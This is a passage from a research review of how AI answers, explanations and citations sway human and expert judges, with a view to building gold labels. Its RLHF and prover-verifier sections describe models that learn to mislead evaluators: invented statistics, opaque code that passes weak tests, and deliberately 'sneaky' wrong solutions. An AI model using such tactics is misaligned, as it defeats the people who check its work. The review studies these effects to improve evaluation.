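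Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Without explanations, the standard model raised it by 2.9 points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, a gap of 14.2 points between the two. About four-fifths of that gap was harm relative to working alone. This proportion may not hold for the Lahore trial, which used a different task and different advice, but it shows that a gap of that size can be mostly harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations also lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

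The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The improvement was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have undone more than half of the harm. Clinicians who had explanations were still clearly less accurate with the biased model than with no model.

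### Errors that models make by themselves

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied real errors by CORA, a system that searches medical sources and answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, and could then change their own answer.

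The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. On 48 occasions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. If these first answers had been used as blind labels, each would have exposed a mistake by the model. After the physicians saw CORA's answer, only 31 of the 48 were still correct.

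Physicians also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no supporting source, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A plausible wrong answer is more likely to have sources that appear to support it, and it might persuade a physician even without them. A physician already inclined to switch may also read a source more generously. Still, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, which is a high rate for people who had just worked out that answer themselves.

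One trial in real consultations found no sign that physicians copied a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who worked with and without a chatbot called PreA. A classifier's performance at telling the two sets of notes apart was consistent with chance. The trial also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

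This result is evidence that physicians don't routinely adopt whatever a model writes. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and a few copied mistakes would hardly change the notes as a whole. The chatbot's influence would also be hard to detect if it usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

### Written reasoning and bare answers

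Some general practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, named fluent, plausible-sounding answers as a possible source of bias. Three trainees recalled a case in which a model's output had nearly swayed them. Interviews can't show whether the same answer would have had less effect without the fluent prose, and Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

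*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with images. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

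Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the short-answer group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Length alone does not explain the results, because the lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step arguments, but radiologists who saw them did not do significantly better than those without AI. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, the lists also made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

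But the formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right. It diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with short answers, so a radiologist who copied the output would have scored five points higher with the reasoning. That could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The short answers also averaged 63 words and sometimes interpreted the scan, so they gave more than a bare diagnosis. A cleaner test would give physicians the same wrong diagnosis with and without an argument for it.

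Other studies found that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest-imaging study in which better rationales led readers to accept more suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer of the incorrect ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

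*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations mattered less. Participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference well within chance. If expert labelers behave similarly, most of the model's influence would remain if they saw its answer but not its reasoning.

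## Human judges shown explanations, citations and stated confidence

In several experiments, people judged whether an answer or claim was correct while researchers varied what appeared beside it, such as an explanation, a list of sources or wording that expressed the model's confidence. Most of the judges were members of the public who could rarely have checked the answers from their own knowledge, but one study used specialist physicians.

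### Explanations compared with source passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Half of the claims were false. Other crowdworkers had written them from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool readers.

One group of 16 judges saw only the claims. Another group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, which contained all the necessary evidence for about four claims in five. A third group saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on the same passages, but not the passages themselves. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

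Judges were right 59% of the time with the claims alone, 73% with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations. They took about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, judges who saw its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for judges with no help and 54% for those with passages.

When ChatGPT's true-or-false verdict was wrong, judges who saw its explanation answered correctly 35% of the time and agreed with ChatGPT the other 65%. Unaided judges gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time, so the explanations account for only about 14 of the 65 percentage points. Many judges wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it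 contradicted itself.

Showing judges the passages along with the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. They were right on 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, between the results for explanations alone and passages alone. With 16 judges per group, either difference could be due to chance. The judges shown both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably did not ignore the passages.

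### Arguments for and against an answer

Si and colleagues showed another group two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, these judges were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for judges who saw only that explanation. When it was right, they were less accurate than those judges, at 73% compared with 87%.

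At these rates, the ordinary explanation produces more accurate labels than the two-sided one as long as ChatGPT is wrong about fewer than 40% of the claims, and it was wrong about 22%. But the two-sided explanation is better for an evaluator who wants to catch ChatGPT's mistakes. Judges caught 56% of them with the two-sided explanation, 35% with the ordinary one, and 54% with passages and no explanation. Part of the two-sided version's advantage over the ordinary one may come from leaving out ChatGPT's overall verdict.

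Explanations for both sides of a claim can leave judges with only two conflicting assertions. Part of one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he ranks third, while its argument against correctly put him fifth. A judge without the records has no good way to choose between them. Other claims were easier to judge because ChatGPT failed to defend the wrong side and gave the same answer in both explanations.

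*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a wider range of formats on questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The judges were high school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. They saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

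The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each also saw either the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments separately from the trace. For the one-sided version, the researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.

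| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |

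Judges who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Judges who saw the full trace accepted right and wrong answers each about seven points more often than judges who saw both arguments.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates, a simple measure of how well judges told right from wrong, was as large with the trace as with two-sided arguments. The advantage of two-sided arguments was that judges accepted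 fewer wrong answers.

The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, and its 95% confidence interval is nearly 20 points wide. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided argument as with two-sided arguments (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). The difference between two-sided arguments and the answer alone could be due to chance. Still, with a different task and model, Si and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer errors with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

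It is less clear why the argument against an answer helps. In one example, the model answered a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer listed slips that someone could make on the problem but identified no actual mistake. Such a list may only remind judges that the answer could be wrong. This is weaker opposition than in a debate, where two models each try to persuade the judge.

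Judges were poor at recognizing which explanations helped them. When they called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. If experts are similar, a labeler's finding an explanation useful is not good evidence that her label is right.

### False trust and false acceptance

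The last column of the table gives Palod and colleagues' main measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept. False trust was highest among judges who saw only the answer, but the false acceptance rate was highest among those who saw a one-sided argument.

The rankings differ because false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also depends on how many right answers judges accept. Suppose judges see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With the answer alone, they accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, so false trust is 47%. With a one-sided argument, they accept 74 right and 58 wrong, so false trust falls to 44% even though they accept four more wrong answers.

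False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust with a one-sided argument would fall from 44% to 8%, even though people would still accept 58% of the wrong answers.

False trust is a sensible measure for ordinary users, who need to know how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong before they act on it. An evaluator building a gold set needs the false acceptance rate, which is the share of the model's mistakes that the labels will count as correct. False trust also varied little between the formats, from 40.9% to 47.3%, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

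### Links to sources and visible contradictions

Passages on the screen are easy to consult, but chatbots usually provide links that the reader has to open. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 US adults answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers chose 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each participant saw eight of Theta's answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The links led to real, relevant pages, so participants who had them could check the answer.

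Without an explanation or links, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers. An explanation raised this to 82.8%, while links alone lowered it to 68.2%. With both, it was 76.9%, so most of the benefit of the links disappeared when an explanation appeared above them. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern with passages, although their difference was less certain.

These agreement rates exaggerate Theta's influence. Participants agreed with only 67.2% of the right answers when they had no explanation or links, a lower rate than for the wrong answers. The researchers had selected questions that people tend to get wrong, so many participants who agreed with a wrong answer probably already believed it. The differences between formats are more informative than the overall agreement rates.

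Most participants never opened a link (189 of 308). When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

Some explanations contained enough information to refute the answer they supported. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers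 had not planted them, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, the high rate of agreement suggests that many participants either did not notice the contradiction or did not act on it.

When Theta was wrong, explanations and links also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers, from 4.92 with neither to 5.61 with both on a seven-point scale. An evaluator who keeps only the labels that annotators feel sure about could therefore keep many of the labels that Theta influenced.

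### Confidence that readers infer from wording and length

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users normally see only text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those probabilities with the confidence that readers inferred from the text. The 301 US participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Some questions were trivia, and others came from a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school to professional level. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the multiple-choice answers, and people without expertise score close to chance on that test.

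The researchers measured two gaps between readers and models. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matches accuracy. If a model assigns 46% to its answer and the reader gives it a 95% chance of being correct, the reader's estimate is far too high if the model's is about right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A reader who gives every answer 60% could be well calibrated on average but unable to tell which answers are wrong.

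Steyvers and colleagues found that readers overestimated language models' accuracy when shown the models' default explanations. They then had the models rewrite their explanations at three lengths and with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Readers trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

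Stated confidence helps people who use a model's answers, but a labeler who accepts every answer that sounds confident will miss the model's confident mistakes. An evaluator can't find these mistakes by looking at the model's confidence either.

Models' confidence is also an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a study in which, on average, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In an example from the paper, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers would also discard more than half of the correct ones.

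People may have trouble judging an AI's output by anything other than its confidence score. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores. An expert could do better by using her own knowledge, but then the confidence score is of little use for the gold label.

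### Citations shown to specialist physicians

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a change in display on 149 practicing US physicians. The physicians compared pairs of answers to clinical questions in their own specialties, without seeing the systems' names. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, and three general-purpose models. The physicians would have known some of the answers or been able to assess them from experience.

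The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the physicians to see the text alone and the rest to see the text with citations. For each pair of answers, physicians said which was better on five qualities, including accuracy and ease of verification. A system's score was its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 points with text alone and 35.7 points with citations. Feng and colleagues report no direct test of this 11-point increase, but their confidence intervals imply a 95% range of roughly 1 to 21 points. The range could be wider, because they calculated the intervals by resampling questions, not physicians, and only 49 physicians saw citations.

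The other changes were larger. OpenEvidence's lead rose from 26.2 to 59.7 points for ease of verification and from 30.9 to 51.6 for completeness. Citations can make an answer easier to verify, but it is less obvious why they should make it more complete, since they don't add any medical advice. Physicians may have counted the references as part of the answer, or their good impression of the references may have affected their other ratings.

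The change in accuracy ratings has several possible causes. Physicians may have recognized reliable journals or followed a citation and confirmed a fact, which would be reasonable uses of evidence. But they probably did little checking, since the median comparison across the whole study took 127 seconds, including the time to read two answers and give five ratings. Citations may also have revealed which system wrote an answer, and about half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. Partly for this reason, the researchers treated the results with citations as secondary. OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, but the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analyzed the ratings without knowing which system was which.

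The experiment gives fairly good evidence that visible citations change how experts rate accuracy, but it can't show whether the ratings became more correct. Physicians said which of two answers they preferred, and there was no separate record of which answers contained errors. Citations could have helped them notice mistakes in some comparisons and led them to overlook mistakes in others.

The physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8's win difference for accuracy was 7.1 points when its answer was longer and minus 20.9 when it was shorter. The other systems showed the same pattern. Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, the researchers did not vary length on its own, so the longer answers may really have been more accurate. Still, expertise may not prevent the preference for length that Steyvers and colleagues found in the public.

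### Experts at the edge of their knowledge

Results from non-experts are most relevant to questions an expert can follow but not solve. Palod and colleagues chose high school graduates so that their participants would be in this position. A chemist grading a hard problem from another branch of chemistry may be in the same position, since she understands the terms and methods but can't reproduce the answer without a lot of work. But she can solve a routine problem in her own field and compare her answer with the one she is grading.

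Palod and colleagues' results varied with how well judges thought they knew the problem. When judges said they might solve it given more time, they were right about 47.4% of answers shown alone and 64.0% of those shown with two-sided arguments. When they said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80.0% and 61.5%. These are subsets of about 200 judgments per condition, and the judges assessed their own knowledge. Judges who said they knew the answer also had to enter it before seeing the model's, which may have made them harder to sway. A format that helps uncertain judges therefore may not help confident ones.

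Experts, too, seem easier to influence when a task is hard for them, as the pathologists in Kiani and colleagues' experiment were on the hardest slides. Persuasive explanations probably still work on experts when they can no longer check the answer.

The size of the effect is much harder to generalize to experts. The non-experts were close to guessing before they saw any explanation, so they had little skill for a bad explanation to undermine. An expert who would catch 80% of a model's errors working alone has more accuracy to lose. But she is also harder to mislead, because she knows which steps usually go wrong, can consult reference works and may spend an hour on a problem that a paid participant judges in a few minutes.

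As in the medical experiments, errors were also more frequent than they would be with a strong model. Half of the answers were wrong in Palod and colleagues' experiment and in the one with Theta, and the researchers had a model write explanations defending them. The mistakes a strong model still makes may be on questions that specialists also find difficult. No experiment described here gave experts the same wrong answers to such questions with and without an explanation, so the experts' false acceptance rate could be well below the high school graduates' 58% or close to it.

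## Human judges facing models trained or told to persuade

Developers train most language models partly on people's approval of their answers. This can leave a model with the mistakes that people tend to miss, so its mistakes are not a random sample of all possible mistakes.

### How training on approval selects errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because people approve some wrong answers, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly. Training makes the kinds of answers people approve more common and the kinds they reject rarer, whether or not they are right.

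Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Of its 300 mistakes, 200 are obvious and judges accept 10% of them. The other 100 are subtle and judges accept 80%. In total, judges accept 100 of the 300 wrong answers, or 33%.

Training now penalizes the obvious mistakes. The model learns the right answer to 100 of the questions it got obviously wrong, and on another 80 it switches to a wrong answer that looks right. It now makes 200 mistakes, 20 obvious and 180 subtle. Judges who are as careful as before accept 146 of them, or 73%. If they also accept every right answer, the model's approval rate rises from 80% to 94.6%, while its accuracy rises only from 70% to 80%.

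The false acceptance rate can rise even if the model never learns to make its mistakes more convincing. For example, judges might accept 100 of a model's 300 wrong answers, including 80 of the 100 with subtle mistakes. If training corrected the 200 obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones unchanged, judges would accept 80 wrong answers instead of 100, but the rate would rise from 33% to 80%. To show that training made a model more misleading, researchers have to compare its wrong answers to the same questions before and after training.

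Training a model on human approval tends to leave in the mistakes that raters miss. This affects gold labels to the extent that expert labelers miss the same kinds of mistakes. An expert who knows the subject better than the raters will catch some of the mistakes those raters missed.

### A test on reading and programming

The first direct test with human evaluators was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the reading task, the model received two possible answers to a question about a long passage, then chose one and argued for it. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The correct answers came from groups of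 three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's official tests (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They also dropped candidates who did badly in practice rounds, including some who simply agreed with the model.

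The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

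| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely increased. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be explained by the model correcting obvious mistakes. The reading task had only two options, so the model chose the same wrong option both times and only its argument changed. The new arguments probably account for most of the roughly 24-point increase.

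Evaluators did not become less careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the model's training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading conditions and for 90% in programming, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

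The reading model also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical, and some arguments started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

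Evaluators gave their answers on a five-step scale of confidence. After the model was trained, evaluators in the reading task marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew that solutions to hard problems often contain hidden bugs. The payment scheme discouraged "unsure" answers, so these confidence levels aren't true probabilities. Still, as in the experiment with Theta, discarding uncertain labels would have left many wrong answers marked correct in the reading task.

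As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a better reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance rose much less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators more often said they were unsure. In programming, evaluators' confidence matched their accuracy better. This supports the idea that the flawed rewards, not RLHF itself, made the models misleading.

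The reading results are weak evidence about experts who have time to work. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would read only a fifth of one in three minutes. Even before the model's training, evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The programming results are more relevant because evaluators could check the answers by running them. False acceptance still rose by 18 percentage points, although only ten students took part.

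### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment. They report that, while training the reading model, the code cut passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question, according to an assessment by GPT-4o. The reward models received no passage at all. The reading model could therefore hardly increase its reward by finding the right answer, but it could do so by arguing better.

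Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could take in the full passages and giving the passages to the reward model as well. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. They then reintroduced the missing information problems but kept the newer model and their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened passages alone don't explain the original pattern.

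They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. They did not rerun the training for this task or repeat any of the human evaluations.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was intentional, because real raters can't check everything either. But their paper does not mention this and presents the setup as standard practice. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training has that effect.

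The objection is convincing on this point, but it doesn't undermine most of the human results. People accepted the same wrong option far more often when a better argument came with it, whatever had produced the argument. The rerun also suggests that selection is likely to be strongest when the reward source can't check the answer. The model may then learn to disguise its mistakes, whereas a source that can check teaches it to correct them. Human raters can't check answers to questions beyond their expertise, and these are also the questions for which evaluators most need expert labels.

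### Training solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school math problems to test whether a different training reward could make a model's answers easier to check. For comparison, they first trained a model only to reach the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

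In the main experiment, 75 contractors judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers later excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left nearly 16,000 judgments.

A prover-verifier game trains two models in turn. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the prover, then learns to write solutions that the verifier finds convincing. It is rewarded for correct solutions in its helpful role and for wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the new solutions and repeat the process. As the verifier becomes harder to fool, the helpful prover has to make its correct solutions easy to tell apart from clever wrong ones.

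Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's original ones, and the model solved substantially more problems than it had before training. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge. In one, two roommates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution calculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the roommates buy four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that number. A judge who follows the reasoning without redoing the division will probably accept the answer.

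The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot with ten contractors, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in later rounds, while practice would have raised it. The pilot also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary training on approval. Contractors' accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, but with so few people, this is weak evidence that such training is harmless. The researchers also retrained the verifier after each round, which makes it harder for a model to keep exploiting the same weakness.

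Together with Wen and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that the same person can judge one model's mistakes well and another's poorly, depending on what each model's training rewarded. An evaluator who measures how often experts accept one model's wrong answers therefore can't assume the rate will hold for its successor.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each can help the judge by exposing mistakes in the other's case. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. A labeler who grades an answer with an explanation beside it is in a similar position to the consultancy judge, except that the labeler's model chose its own answer. Debaters can also reply to each other, which was not possible in the paired explanations that a single model wrote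 for Si and colleagues' judges.

Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better with debate than with consultancy, according to Kirchner and colleagues. Khan and colleagues (2024) optimized models only to persuade, without telling them which answers were correct, and found that debates between these models helped both human and model judges. Both studies mainly used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, which makes the results easier to compare. Persuasive skill raised false acceptance when one model argued alone, but it could improve judgments when an equally persuasive opponent argued the other side.

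The judges in these debates could not see the passage, so the debaters' quotations gave them useful evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Parrish and colleagues (2022) earlier found no improvement in accuracy in a study with human debaters and judges under time pressure. An expert labeler normally has the full problem or patient record, so she would probably gain less from debate than judges who depended on the debaters for evidence.

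Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which the judge could see the whole problem, but they used models as judges. In each of five pairings, a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming problems or visual puzzles. In the debate condition, a critic also read the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The comparison condition had only the answer and the answering model's defense of it.

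The critic improved the judge's performance in three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the rate of rejecting right answers hardly changed. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had the critic's response. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. With five pairings, the researchers can't separate the effect of checking from other differences between the models.

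If people respond in the same way, a critic will help experts who check each of its objections, but those who accept its opinion without checking will only replace one model's influence with another's. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

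Experiments that assign a model a wrong answer to defend may also understate how convincing a model's own mistakes are. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) measured models' views on subjective questions before having them argue, and found that they were more persuasive when defending positions that matched those views. Subjective questions have no correct answer, so the study can't show how often a judge would accept a factual mistake. But if the pattern holds for facts, a model would argue more persuasively for a wrong answer it reached itself than for one a researcher assigned.

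### Changing opinions and changing labels

AI systems can also persuade people better than skilled human speakers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who researched the topics in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

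The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then spent about eight hours studying the AI's methods still did 4.1 points worse than AI. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional fundraisers increased them by 6.6 pence.

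AI seems to have won by providing more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The total number of these claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A long explanation could sway a labeler in the same way if they have no time to check each statement.

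But the experiments don't show that AI can persuade experts to give wrong labels. The experts in them were trying to persuade ordinary survey participants. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, whereas a model whose answers need labels has usually just been asked a question.

A policy opinion also has no correct answer, so someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a proposal has not made an error. A factual label can be wrong, but the expert can often check it by working through the proof, running the program or rereading the patient's record. Such checks, if she makes them, limit how far an argument can move her. A 13-point change in her confidence would also leave most labels unchanged, because a yes-or-no label changes only when her confidence crosses the threshold between the two answers. Labels on which she was nearly undecided would be the most exposed.

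Persuasion can do more lasting damage to a label than to an opinion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An expert usually records her label soon after reading the model's argument, and evaluators may still use that label long after the argument has stopped influencing her.

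## Annotation experiments that compare assisted with unassisted labels

Annotation experiments give the most direct evidence about gold labels, because participants produce the kind of dataset that evaluators use. Researchers can score the same model output against labels made with and without the model's suggestions, so any difference in score comes from the labels.

### The case for pre-annotation

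Linguists used pre-annotation decades before today's language models. *Building a large annotated corpus of English* (Marcus et al., 1993) describes an early example from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text labeled with grammatical structure. A program first labeled each word with a part of speech, such as noun or verb, and annotators then corrected its mistakes.

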